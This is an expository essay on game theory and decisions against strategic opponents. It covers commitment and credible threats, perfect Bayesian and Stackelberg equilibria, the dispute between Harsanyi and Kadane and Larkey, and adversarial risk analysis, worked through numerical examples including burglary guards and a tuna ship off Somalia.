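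### Empty threats and reasoning back from the end

The monopolist would like the entrant to expect a price war, and could announce one in advance. If the entrant believes the announcement and stays out, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But once the entrant is in, the monopolist has to choose between payoffs of 50 and 0, and the announcement doesn't change them. Subgame perfection excludes this threat for the same reason it excluded (L, l) in Rosenthal's game. Rasmusen traces the argument to Chicago School economists such as McGee, who objected in 1958 that a price war would hurt the incumbent more than sharing the market would.

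The argument applies to a single episode that nobody expects to recur. A monopolist with many possible rivals might fight one of them to deter the others. A monopolist might also have a way to commit itself to fighting, and Rasmusen recommends modelling any such commitment as an earlier move in the game. The monopolist then moves first, the other firm stays out, and there is no price war.

Backward induction is more useful when there are several steps. Rasmusen applies it to lawsuits with little chance of success. Suppose filing a suit costs the plaintiff 5. A trial would cost the plaintiff another 20 and the defendant 30, and the plaintiff would have a one in ten chance of winning 100. At the last step, the plaintiff would be spending 20 to win 10 on average, and so would drop the case. The defendant foresees this and refuses to settle, even though a trial would cost it 30. The plaintiff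 foresees the refusal and does not file.

Now suppose the plaintiff pays the lawyer's 20 in advance, with no refund. The plaintiff would then go to trial, because it costs nothing more and wins 10 on average. A trial would cost the defendant 40 on average, including damages, so the defendant will settle for anything up to 40. A plaintiff who files, pays the lawyer and collects 40 ends up 15 ahead. Paying in advance makes the threat to pursue the suit credible, even though the suit is no stronger than before.

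This reasoning assumes that nobody makes a mistake at the last step. A strategy passes the *trembling hand* test if it is still a best response when the other player has a tiny chance of making any move by mistake. Reliance passes in Rosenthal's game because it yields 10, compared with a safe 9.75, and a tiny chance of l doesn't close that gap. If the chance of l is above 1/28, the safe option is better. The test catches strategies that depend on an exact tie but not those with a thin margin, which can be nearly as dangerous for a first mover.

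### Beliefs about moves the second mover didn't see

Subgame perfection rules out little when the second mover doesn't know exactly what has happened. Suppose the entrant can build a small plant or a large one, and the monopolist sees the entry but not the plant's size. An entrant with a large plant has borrowed so heavily that a price war would soon bankrupt it, which makes fighting worthwhile for the monopolist.

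| | Monopolist would share | Monopolist would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |
| Enter with a small plant | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| Enter with a large plant | 30, 40 | −20, 60 |

The monopolist's decision is no longer a separate game, because it depends on what the monopolist thinks the entrant has built. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, addressed this by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. Every decision, even at a point that play should never reach, has to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given what the player believes about the moves so far. The economist Giacomo Bonanno uses their term *assessment* for the combination of a strategy for each player and beliefs at each point where someone might have to choose.

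A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is an assessment in which every strategy is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes's rule at every point that play has a positive chance of reaching. Bayes's rule does not determine beliefs at points that play has no chance of reaching. A *sequential equilibrium* also requires the beliefs at those points to be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes's rule would produce if every player made every possible move with some small, shrinking probability.

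In one sequential equilibrium of the plant game, the firm enters with a small plant and the monopolist, expecting a small plant, shares the market. In another, the firm stays out because the monopolist would fight. If the monopolist puts probability m on a large plant, its expected payoff is 60m from fighting and 40m + 50(1 − m) from sharing, so it fights when m exceeds 5/7. Bayes's rule doesn't determine m in the second equilibrium because the firm never enters. The trembles can produce any value of m, including one above 5/7 if a firm that enters by mistake usually builds a large plant.

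That belief is odd, because a small plant is better for the entrant than a large one whether the monopolist shares or fights. Stricter definitions of equilibrium would exclude the belief, but the first mover's best policy still depends on what the second mover would think after a surprise, and the first mover may have no evidence about that. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) also found that beliefs that pass the trembles test may not fit any single conjecture about how the opponents are playing, although Kreps and Wilson had claimed they would.

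### Turning unknown preferences into types

The entrant in these examples knows the monopolist's payoffs. When a first mover doesn't know the other side's payoffs, reasoning about its interests may never end. Suppose firms A and B compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. A's best price depends on what A thinks B's costs are. It also depends on what A thinks B believes about A's costs, since that affects B's price, and on what A thinks B believes about A's beliefs. Harsanyi considered this regress the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, writes that the US government financed the research that led to Harsanyi's papers because it wanted ways to analyse Soviet behaviour.

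Harsanyi's types and common prior stop the regress, because a type includes the player's beliefs about others as well as costs and resources. Suppose the probability is 1/3 that both firms have low costs, 1/3 that both have high costs, and 1/6 for each mixed case. If firm A has low costs, it believes B has low costs with probability 2/3. A also knows that a low-cost B would assign probability 2/3 to A having low costs, and a high-cost B would assign 1/3. Each further layer of beliefs can be calculated from the same four probabilities.

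The method also covers uncertainty about what the other player can do. If A doesn't know whether B can build a second factory, the model can include a type of B for whom building one would be ruinous. That type never builds, so it has the same effect on A as a B who can't build one.

In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, every type of every player plays a best response given its own beliefs. For a first mover whose policy is visible and binding, the equilibrium rule becomes

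choose a to maximise the sum over types t of Pr(t) × u₁(a, b\*(a, t)),

where b\*(a, t) is the best response of type t to policy a. The probabilities here belong to the second mover's preferences, and the theory works out the actions.

### What a visible commitment can gain

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a small game to show how much a first mover can gain when it can foresee the response. As before, the first mover's payoff is listed first.

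| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players choose simultaneously, U is better for the first mover in both columns. The second mover expects U and picks left, so the first mover gets 1. Minimax also recommends U, which guarantees 1.

Now suppose the first mover commits to D and the second mover sees it. The second mover gets 1 from right and 0 from left, so it picks right, and the first mover gets 2. The first mover does better with the action that looked worse in both columns, because the choice of row now affects the choice of column. The commitment has to be binding, because once the second mover has picked right, the first mover would like to switch to U and get 3. A second mover who expected that switch would pick left.

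A random policy does better still. If the first mover commits to playing U with probability x, the second mover gets x from left and 1 − x from right, so it picks right whenever x is below 1/2. The first mover then gets 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, which is 2.49 at x = 0.49. At x = 1/2 the second mover is indifferent, and the first mover gets 2.5 if the second mover picks right but only 0.5 if it picks left. A minimax first mover stays with U because of that possible 0.5.

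So far the first mover has known the second mover's preferences. Suppose instead that the second mover has the payoffs in the table with probability q and otherwise is a type that always picks left. The half-and-half policy earns 2.5 from the ordinary type and 0.5 from the other, so it is worth

2.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 2q.

U earns 1 from both types, so the half-and-half policy is better only if q exceeds 1/4. No other policy beats both of these. When x is below one half, raising it increases the payoff from either type. When x is above one half, both types pick left and the first mover gets only x, which is largest when x is 1. For a first mover who can't randomise, the only alternative to U is D, which earns 2q and so is better only if q exceeds 1/2.

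If q is 0.9, the half-and-half policy is worth 2.3, and a minimax first mover who chooses U gives up 1.3 to guard against a type that appears one time in ten. If q is 0.2, equilibrium reasoning also leads to U.

The advantage of commitment extends beyond this game. A first mover can always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The second mover's part is still a best response, so the first mover can get at least its equilibrium payoff, provided the second mover doesn't switch to another equally good response. To allow for such switches, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compared whole sets of payoffs. The first mover's best equilibrium payoff with commitment is at least as high as its best Nash payoff, and its worst equilibrium payoff with commitment is at least as high as its worst Nash payoff.

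The theorem applies to two-player games in which the first mover's policy is binding, the second mover sees it and plays a best response, and the first mover is free to randomise. If the first mover can't randomise, commitment can leave it worse off. The tax authority in the earlier example averages −2.25 with random inspections, but would get −3 at best if it had to announce a single business and always inspect it.

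Partial commitment can also backfire. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, studied leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and choose within it later, like a firm that promises to produce between 10 and 20 units. If the available sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, the leader's payoff stays between its simultaneous-play and full-commitment payoffs. With other collections of sets, it can fall below even the leader's lowest simultaneous-play payoff.

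### Computing the commitment policy

With one type of second mover, the calculation is quick. The first mover takes each possible response b in turn and finds the best policy that makes b a best response. If x(a) is the probability of playing a, the problem for each b is

choose the x(a) to maximise Σ x(a) u₁(a, b), subject to Σ x(a) u₂(a, b) ≥ Σ x(a) u₂(a, b′) for every other response b′.

The probabilities must be non-negative and add to 1. Each of these problems is a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently even when it is large. The first mover solves one for each response and keeps the policy with the highest payoff. In Conitzer's game, left is a best response when x is at least 1/2, and the best policy in that range earns 1. Right is a best response when x is at most 1/2, and the best policy in that range earns 2.5.

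The problem is much harder when the second mover could be one of several types. The first mover can't tell them apart, so it must set one policy for all of them, and a change that improves one type's response may worsen another's. The direct method is to solve a linear program for every combination of responses. With ten types and five possible responses for each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million.

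In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) credit Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with the first study, in 2006, of how hard these computations are. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem is *NP-hard* when there are several types. This means that any method that solved every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the game's size could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows such a method. Integer-programming methods can still solve many cases much faster than a search through every combination.

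Sauerberg and Oesterheld asked what happens if the first mover can also promise payments. In their example, a first mover with no commitment plays Bottom, the second mover replies with Middle, and the first mover gets 0. The first mover's payoff again comes first in each cell.

| | First mover plays Top | First mover plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Second mover plays Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Second mover plays Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
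| Second mover plays Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the first mover commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and to paying the second mover 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the three responses is then worth 2/3 to the second mover, and if it picks Left, the first mover gets 1/3 on average. The first mover can't get a positive payoff in this game with only the payment or only the random policy. Finding the best commitment remains NP-hard even with payments when there are several types of second mover. If only the first mover has several types, the best random commitment is easy to compute, with or without payments.

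### Relying on favourable ties

The payment scheme works as described only if an indifferent second mover picks Left, and the plaintiff who demands exactly 40 needs an indifferent defendant to accept. These ties are common because a first mover seeking the best payoff tends to stop at the point where the second mover is about to switch. The usual solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that the second mover breaks ties in the first mover's favour. The *weak* version assumes that the second mover breaks them against the first mover, but it may not exist. In Conitzer's game, the first mover can then get as close as it likes to 2.5 but never reaches it, so no policy is best.

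The abstract of *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* calls favourable tie-breaking "unlikely" in real-world applications. Defenders of the assumption reply that the first mover doesn't need the second mover's goodwill, because giving up a little turns the tie into a strict preference. For example, a plaintiff can ask for 39.99, and the first mover in Conitzer's game can play U 49.9 per cent of the time.

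Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that this reply doesn't always work. In one example, a defender has a single patrol, which can cover either sites 1, 2 and 3 together or site 4 alone. The attacker sees the probability of each option and picks one site to attack.

| Site | Attacker's payoff, no patrol | Attacker's payoff, patrol present | Defender's payoff, no patrol | Defender's payoff, patrol present |
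|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

Let c be the probability that the patrol covers the first three sites. Attacking them is worth 1 − 2c, 2(1 − 2c) and 3(1 − 2c) to the attacker, respectively. Of the three, site 3 is the most attractive if c is below one half, and site 1 is if c is above one half. At exactly one half, all three are worth 0 and site 4 is worth −2. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender sets c at one half and assumes that the attacker will choose site 2, which is worth 50 to the defender.

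No adjustment can make the attacker strictly prefer site 2. If the defender moves c slightly in either direction, the attacker goes to site 1 or site 3 and the defender gets about 0. The defender's best reliable policy is to set c just above 9/14, so that the attacker prefers site 4. This earns the defender about 8.8, far less than the 50 that the standard solution predicts.

Guo and colleagues call this solution an *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*. To find it, the first mover discards every response that no policy can make strictly best and then solves the problem as before. Responses that are always worth the same to the second mover count as one, and the first mover assumes it will face whichever of them is worst for itself. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this method took almost the same computing time as the standard one.

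They also proved that the favourable assumption is safe when the patrol can skip any site on its route, as long as the attacked site has some coverage. In the example, if the patrol sometimes skipped site 2, the attacker would clearly prefer that site and the defender would lose very little. But air marshals on a series of connecting flights can't skip the middle one, and Guo and colleagues point out that scheduling software for the US Federal Air Marshal Service incorporated the favourable assumption. They generated random games in ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and several patrols. Across the settings, the standard solution overstated what the defender could secure in 18 to 38 per cent of games, and a different policy would have secured more in 4 to 14 per cent. Because the payoffs were random, these figures don't show how often real patrol schedules have the problem.

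### Does the first mover need a common prior?

In the two-type version of Conitzer's game, only the first mover uses q. The second mover sees the policy and knows its own payoffs, so its best response doesn't depend on how common its type is. A first mover with a visible and binding policy can therefore use its own probabilities over types, even if no one else shares them.

A common prior matters when the second mover has to guess the policy. Suppose a buyer can order a part or do without it, and a supplier must decide whether to stock the part before hearing from the buyer. Doing without is worth 6 to the buyer. An order is worth 10 if the part is in stock and 0 if it isn't. An ordinary supplier who stocks the part gains 3 if an order comes and loses 2 if none does. Other suppliers have no warehouse and never stock the part. The buyer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the supplier is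 ordinary. If both sides know this, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer orders, for an expected payoff of 8, and ordinary suppliers stock the part.

But suppose the supplier thinks the buyer's probability is only 0.5. An order would then be worth at most 5 to the buyer, so the supplier expects no order and leaves the shelf empty. The buyer orders and gets 0. The buyer was right about how common ordinary suppliers are, and the supplier responded sensibly to its own beliefs. The buyer's mistake was to assume the supplier knew that the buyer's probability was 0.8.

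When both sides have several types, a common prior also restricts how their beliefs fit together. Return to firms A and B, and suppose that A thinks costs in the industry tend to move together. If A's own costs are low, it puts probability 2/3 on B's being low, and if they are high, 1/3. The odds that A gives to a low-cost rival are therefore four times as high in the first case. B thinks the two firms' costs are unrelated and always puts 1/2 on a low-cost rival, so its odds don't change at all. Under any common prior, this ratio of odds must be the same for both firms, because for each it equals

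Pr(both low) × Pr(both high) ÷ [Pr(only A low) × Pr(only B low)].

A's ratio is 4 and B's is 1, so no common prior can produce both sets of beliefs. Harsanyi called games like this inconsistent. Harsanyi (1968) showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* that when a basic distribution exists, it is essentially unique. According to *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, a game's Nash equilibria are well defined even without consistent beliefs. With consistent beliefs, they are also the equilibria of a game in which nature draws the types from one distribution.

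Harsanyi thought some inconsistencies were only apparent. If B knows something about the industry that A doesn't, a fuller description of B's type may reveal a common prior. This defence is reasonable when the modeller can say what the missing information is. Otherwise the common-prior assumption is very hard to test, because a modeller can explain almost any disagreement by supposing that someone knows something extra. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the relation between such equilibria and ordinary subjective probability as controversial, and Harsanyi later argued over it with Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey.

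The buyer in the parts example can avoid the issue by sending a binding order before the supplier decides what to stock. An ordinary supplier then stocks the part regardless of what it thinks the buyer believes, and the buyer can expect 8.

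## The case for expected value: putting probabilities on the response

A buyer who can't send a binding order has to judge how likely the supplier is to stock the part. Under the expected-value rule, the first mover bases its policy on this kind of judgement. Supporters of the rule argue that nobody can be certain what another person will do, so a first mover should assign probabilities to the second mover's choice, as it would to the weather.

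Rosenthal defended the rule for games in which every player sees all the earlier moves. The players assign a probability to every later choice, including their own if they doubt they will carry out their plans, and work backwards from the end. This is the equilibrium rule's backward induction, except that the players average over the possible responses instead of assuming the single best one.

### Why a sensible person might not maximise

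Rosenthal asked people how large the safe payment would have to be in the million-dollar game before they were indifferent. For most of them, the answer depended on what they knew about the second mover. Even when Rosenthal described the second mover as very sensible and promised both players anonymity, they always named a figure below a million dollars. Rosenthal concluded that people don't treat others' self-interest as completely dependable when the stakes are high enough.

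A second mover might depart from the equilibrium plan for several reasons. It may make a mistake, or decide that working through the whole game isn't worth the effort. It may suspect that the real payoffs differ from those in the model but find a fuller model unmanageable, and so adjust the simple one by intuition. It may also have a different idea of what is rational.

An equilibrium theorist could add each of these possibilities to the game. Rosenthal agreed that this was possible in principle but thought the models would soon become unmanageable. For example, if thinking takes effort, the model has to include a decision about how long to think, and then perhaps another about how long to spend on that decision. Putting a probability on the action itself is simpler.

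Rosenthal also described a game in which the second mover gets a turn only if the first mover has already departed from every Nash equilibrium. The first mover will move again later. A second mover who relies on equilibrium reasoning ignores the departure when predicting that later move, but one who uses probabilities can treat the departure as evidence that the first mover may depart from equilibrium again.

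### How small doubts add up

In another of Rosenthal's games, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or go on. These are the payoffs at the end of the game, with the first mover's listed first.

| Turn | Who chooses | Payoffs if that player stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth from last | First mover | 6, 6 |
| Third from last | Second mover | 5, 9 |
| Second from last | First mover | 8, 8 |
| Last | Second mover | 7, 11 |
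| Nobody stops | | 10, 10 |

On the last turn, the second mover gets 11 by stopping and 10 by going on, so they stop. The first mover foresees this and stops one turn earlier, to get 8 instead of 7. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, and in every Nash equilibrium the first mover stops on the first turn.

Now suppose the players are more likely to make the better choice when more depends on it. If the better choice is worth D more than the other, a player makes it with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, capped at 1. Both players know this.

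- On the last turn, D is 1, so the second mover stops with probability 0.9.
- One turn earlier, going on is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 to the first mover, against 8 for stopping. D is 0.7, so the first mover stops with probability 0.78.
- Before that, going on is worth about 8.64 to the second mover, against 9 for stopping. The probability of stopping falls to about 0.64.
- On the fourth turn from the end, going on is worth about 6.01 to the first mover, against 6 for stopping.

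Going on is now the better choice, though stopping is better on every later turn. The advantage of going on grows as the calculation works back through the earlier turns, and the probability of going on reaches 1 before the calculation gets to the first turn.

Rosenthal didn't expect anyone to believe this exact formula. The same reversal occurs whenever the probabilities depend strongly enough on the payoff differences and everyone knows that they do. But this assumption is demanding, because players must share a theory of each other's mistakes and know that they share it. That requires almost as much common knowledge as a shared belief in perfect self-interest.

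Rosenthal used the argument to explain Selten's chain-store game. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one rival decides whether to enter, in a fixed order. A rival gets 2 if it enters and the chain shares the market, 0 if it enters and the chain fights, and 1 if it stays out. The chain gets 2, 0 and 5 in those three cases. In the last town the chain would share, so the last rival enters. Since nothing can deter that rival, the chain has no reason to fight in the town before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All 20 rivals therefore enter, although many people would expect the chain to fight the early ones.

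The prediction is fragile because a rival stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is more than one half. A fight lowers the chain's payoff by 2, and each rival it deters raises that payoff by 3. If one fight makes every later rival 10 percentage points more likely to stay out, fighting raises the chain's expected payoff when at least seven towns remain. Rosenthal concluded that the chain would keep out a large share of its rivals under many ways of forming the probabilities.

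### Does rationality tell you what to expect?

Rosenthal gave no general method for choosing the probabilities and admitted that this left the theory incomplete. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, rejected the search for such a method. As Levi (1998) summarises their argument in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, a rational player maximises expected utility given its probabilities for the other players' moves, but no standard of rationality dictates those probabilities. In their view, whether the others are rational, and whether they expect rationality in return, are questions of fact that the player must answer with whatever evidence is available.

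On this view, it matters less whether a game is zero-sum or how many people play it, and more whether they play it repeatedly. Repetition provides evidence. Banks, Gallego and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, give a standard formula for using it:

Pr(b) = (starting weight on b + number of times b has occurred) ÷ (total of all weights and occurrences).

If a first mover in Rosenthal's original game faces a series of similar second movers and starts with a weight of 1 on each response, it needs to see 27 favourable responses in a row before relying on the second mover has a higher expected value than the safe option. If it sees one unfavourable response, it needs 54 favourable ones. A more trusting first mover, with starting weights of 9 on the favourable response and 1 on the unfavourable one, needs only 19 in a row. If the game is played only once, there are no earlier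 responses to learn from, so the first mover's probability estimate depends entirely on its starting weights.

Harsanyi (1982) objected that Kadane and Larkey were "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He argued that equilibrium theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubt each other's rationality.

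How useful this information is depends on the game. In Rasmusen's entry game, an entrant that knows the monopolist is rational and would lose 50 in a price war should expect the monopolist to share the market. If the entrant still put a probability of 0.3 on a price war, it would be ignoring what it knows about the monopolist.

In the parts example, by contrast, even a buyer who knows that the supplier has a warehouse may think there is only an even chance that the part is in stock. An order is then worth 5 on average, less than the 6 from doing without, so the buyer does without. If the supplier thinks there is an even chance of an order, stocking the part is worth 0.5, the average of a gain of 3 and a loss of 2, so the supplier stocks it.

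The buyer gets 6 when it could have had 10, and the supplier loses 2. Both sides maximised expected payoff, but the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium. Neither had an irrational belief about the other, since a rational buyer might or might not order and a rational supplier might or might not stock. Knowing that the other side is rational therefore doesn't settle what each should expect. Kadane and Larkey are right that rational players need not reach an equilibrium, and Harsanyi is right that players should treat what they know about each other's rationality as evidence. That knowledge is most useful to a first mover when the second mover sees the policy and the first mover knows the second mover's payoffs.

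Kadane and Larkey wrote a brief reply, and Harsanyi added a rejoinder. In 1983, *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* argued that researchers often mix up claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do decide. The distinction clarifies the dispute, because Harsanyi was describing how rational players behave when they all expect each other to be rational, while Kadane and Larkey were advising one player whose opponents might behave in any way.

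Other writers looked for common ground. Kahan (1983), in *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but thought managers should attend to the differences. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, turned to empirical results, the natural next step from Kadane and Larkey's argument. Rothkopf (1983), in *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, focused mainly on bidding and proposed two models in which competitors partly analyse the situation and partly respond to other influences. A first mover could use such a model to predict opponents who neither calculate perfectly nor act at random.

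Robert Aumann later tried to derive equilibrium from Bayesian rationality. The result is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player gets a private signal recommending an action, the signals may be related, and no player gains by ignoring its own. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that Aumann's claim depends on a common prior, which Kadane and Larkey's players need not have. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, argues that with a common prior, at least one player in every game with imperfect information can't predict the others' strategies from what it privately knows.

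### Simulating the second mover

A first mover who accepts Kadane and Larkey's argument still has to find the probabilities. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) developed a framework for decisions with intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes. Suppose a defender must set a policy that an attacker will see before acting. The defender chooses the policy in four steps.

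1. Write down the attacker's decision: the available attacks, their possible results, and what each result is worth to the attacker.
2. Put a probability distribution on everything in that decision that the defender doesn't know, such as the attacker's goals, attitude to risk and beliefs about the chance of success.
3. For each policy a, draw a value for every unknown and work out the attacker's best response. After many draws, the share in which response b is best gives an estimate of Pr(b | a).
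4. Choose a to maximise the sum over b of Pr(b | a) × u₁(a, b).

In an invented example, a shop owner must decide how many guards to hire before a burglar decides whether to break in. A successful burglary costs the owner 100. A burglar who fails loses 30, and one who succeeds gains the resale value of the loot. The owner doesn't know that value and thinks every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Both know how likely a burglary is to succeed.

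| Policy | Cost of guards | Chance that a burglary succeeds | Loot value above which the burglar tries | Chance of an attempt | Owner's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.8 | 48 |
| One guard | 20 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.3 | 29 |
| Two guards | 35 | 0.1 | 270 | 0 | 35 |

With one guard, for example, the burglar breaks in if 0.3 times the loot value is more than 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the value must be above 70. A computer would estimate the chance of a break-in by drawing values. If the first five were 12, 34, 55, 71 and 93, the burglar would break in twice, for an estimate of 0.4. With more draws, the estimate would approach 0.3. The owner's expected cost is then 20 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 29, so one guard is the best policy.

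A minimax owner assumes that the burglar will always try, expects costs of 60, 50 and 45 with zero, one and two guards, and so hires two. An owner who uses the equilibrium rule and estimates the loot's value at 50 hires one guard and expects to pay 20, because a burglar with loot worth 50 would stay away. If the estimate were 75, that owner would hire two guards. Using the whole range of values avoids relying on a single estimate and includes the cost of burglars whom one guard doesn't deter.

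The simulation can become slow. With ten policies, two responses and a thousand draws at each stage, the direct method in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) needs about 20 million samples. The paper's alternative treats the policy as a random quantity and samples each policy in proportion to its expected utility. The policy sampled most often is the best one, and the number of samples in the paper's formula doesn't grow with the number of policies.

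### A tuna ship off Somalia

*Adversarial Risk Analysis: The Somali Pirates Case* (Sevillano, Rios Insua and Rios, 2012) applied the method to the Spanish owner of a tuna-fishing ship. The owner can sail through the Gulf of Aden without protection, hire one armed guard for 50,000 euros or two for 150,000, or go round the Cape of Good Hope for an extra 500,000. The pirates see the protection and then decide whether to attack this ship, one of three others, or none. If they capture the ship, the owner can abandon it, pay a ransom of 2.3 million euros or ask the navy to intervene.

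The owner puts the chance that an attack succeeds at 0.40 without protection, 0.10 with one guard and 0.05 with two. To predict whether the pirates will attack, the owner also needs to model their decision. In the model, a ransom is worth 2.27 million euros to them after costs. A failed attack costs them the equivalent of 0.53 million, including the value they place on two lost lives, and a rescue by the navy costs them 1.28 million. The owner doesn't know how much the pirates like risk or how they expect a captured ship's owner to respond, so the owner draws both from probability distributions. Under these distributions, the pirates are more likely to expect a rescue by the navy if the ship has guards.

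The simulated probability of an attack was 0.1931 without protection, 0.0181 with one guard and 0.0002 with two. Sevillano and colleagues report 1,000 simulation runs, but a simple count from 1,000 runs couldn't produce 0.0002. Combining these probabilities with the chances of success and the cost of paying the ransom, including the value of any guards' lives lost, gives expected costs of about 178,000 euros without protection, 58,000 with one guard and 150,000 with two. The published solution is for owners with low or moderate risk aversion to hire one guard and pay the ransom if the pirates capture the ship, and for very risk-averse owners to go round the Cape.

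These results depend heavily on the simulated attack probabilities. Sevillano and colleagues also cite a historical estimate that pirates attack 0.5 per cent of ships. At that rate, sailing without protection would cost about 4,600 euros on average, and an owner who doesn't mind risk would hire no guards. Hiring one guard becomes worthwhile only if an unprotected ship's chance of being attacked is above about 6 per cent.

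The simulated figure of 19 per cent is high partly because the pirates have only four ships to choose from, and Sevillano and colleagues note that it would fall if there were more. An owner should therefore find out how many comparable ships will be in the area before relying on it. The historical figure may be too low, because it doesn't account for how pirates pick their targets, and they may prefer this type of ship.

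### The same sum in a different order

When the attacker sees the policy, adversarial risk analysis leads to the same choice as Bayesian equilibrium. Banks and colleagues prove this by rearranging the calculation. Under the equilibrium rule, the defender averages over types t, each of which plays its best response b\*(a, t):

sum over t of Pr(t) × u₁(a, b\*(a, t)).

Many types may have the same best response. If the defender groups them by response and adds up their probabilities, the total for response b is Pr(b | a), and the calculation becomes

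sum over b of Pr(b | a) × u₁(a, b).

In the burglary example, each possible loot value is a type. The equilibrium rule adds up the owner's cost for each type, while adversarial risk analysis first finds that 30 per cent of types will attack a shop with one guard. Both give an expected cost of 29.

Examples in which the two approaches recommend different policies usually use a distribution for one and a single estimate of the attacker's payoffs for the other. The policies then differ because the modeller includes more uncertainty in one approach than in the other, as in Rosenthal's game.

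The source of the probabilities remains in dispute. Harsanyi derived them from a prior that the players share, while Rios Insua and colleagues use the defender's own opinion. But when the policy is visible and binding, the analysis doesn't require a common prior, so an equilibrium theorist can use the defender's opinion too. The advantage of adversarial risk analysis in this setting is practical. It specifies which judgements the defender needs to make and how to combine them.

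Adversarial risk analysis can also include attackers who don't maximise. Banks and colleagues suggest that a defender might put a probability of one third on each of three accounts of how the opponent thinks. If one burglar in ten breaks in whatever the odds, the chance of an attempted break-in with one guard rises from 0.30 to 0.37. One guard then costs 31.1 on average and two cost 36, so the owner still hires one. An equilibrium theorist could get the same result by adding a type of burglar who enjoys burglary enough to try it every time.

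An earlier and less satisfactory proposal for describing imperfect opponents makes the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the attacker. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua object that a maximising attacker would always choose the best attack. The probabilities also depend on an arbitrary zero point. If two attacks have utilities of 1 and 3, their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, but adding 10 to both utilities changes the probabilities to about 0.46 and 0.54 without changing the attacker's preferences. Rosenthal's formula avoids this problem by using differences in utility, though its coefficient still depends on the units.

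### Predicting someone who is predicting you

If the second mover doesn't see the policy, it has to guess what the first mover will do. *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Wang, 2011) quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson's objection that, to predict the second mover, the first mover has to imagine how the second mover predicts the first. That prediction depends on what a sensible person would expect the first mover to do, which is the question the first mover started with. Myerson concluded that the first mover would have to solve both sides' problems at once, as equilibrium theory does.

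Adversarial risk analysis instead limits the number of steps in a player's reasoning about the opponent. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent's reasoning, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. Banks and colleagues describe two people, Daphne and Apollo, making sealed bids for a book. Based on her assumptions about what Apollo expects, Daphne predicts that he will bid 90 per cent of what the book is worth to him. She thinks it is worth between 140 and 200 dollars to him, most likely 170, so she expects a bid between 126 and 180 dollars, most likely 153.

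The book is worth 175 to Daphne, so a bid of x earns her 175 − x if she wins. A bid of 153 has an even chance of winning and is worth 11 on average. With a triangular distribution for Apollo's bid, her best bid is about 156, which is worth about 11.5. (Banks and colleagues print 161.67 as the best bid, but under their assumptions that is worth only about 10.3.)

Rios and Rios Insua would continue to deeper levels of reasoning until the defender has no more information, and then assign a distribution that expresses ignorance. This gives a usable answer without a common prior, but the answer may depend on where the reasoning stops. In such games, adversarial risk analysis and Bayesian equilibrium can recommend different policies. Myerson's objection is strong here, but much weaker when the attacker sees the defence.

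### What if the probabilities are wrong?

A first mover can always produce some probability distribution over the responses, and a simulation can make a guess look more precise than it is. Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, therefore recommend varying the assumptions to see whether the best policy changes. They start with the equilibrium policy based on single estimates and move to adversarial risk analysis if that policy is unstable.

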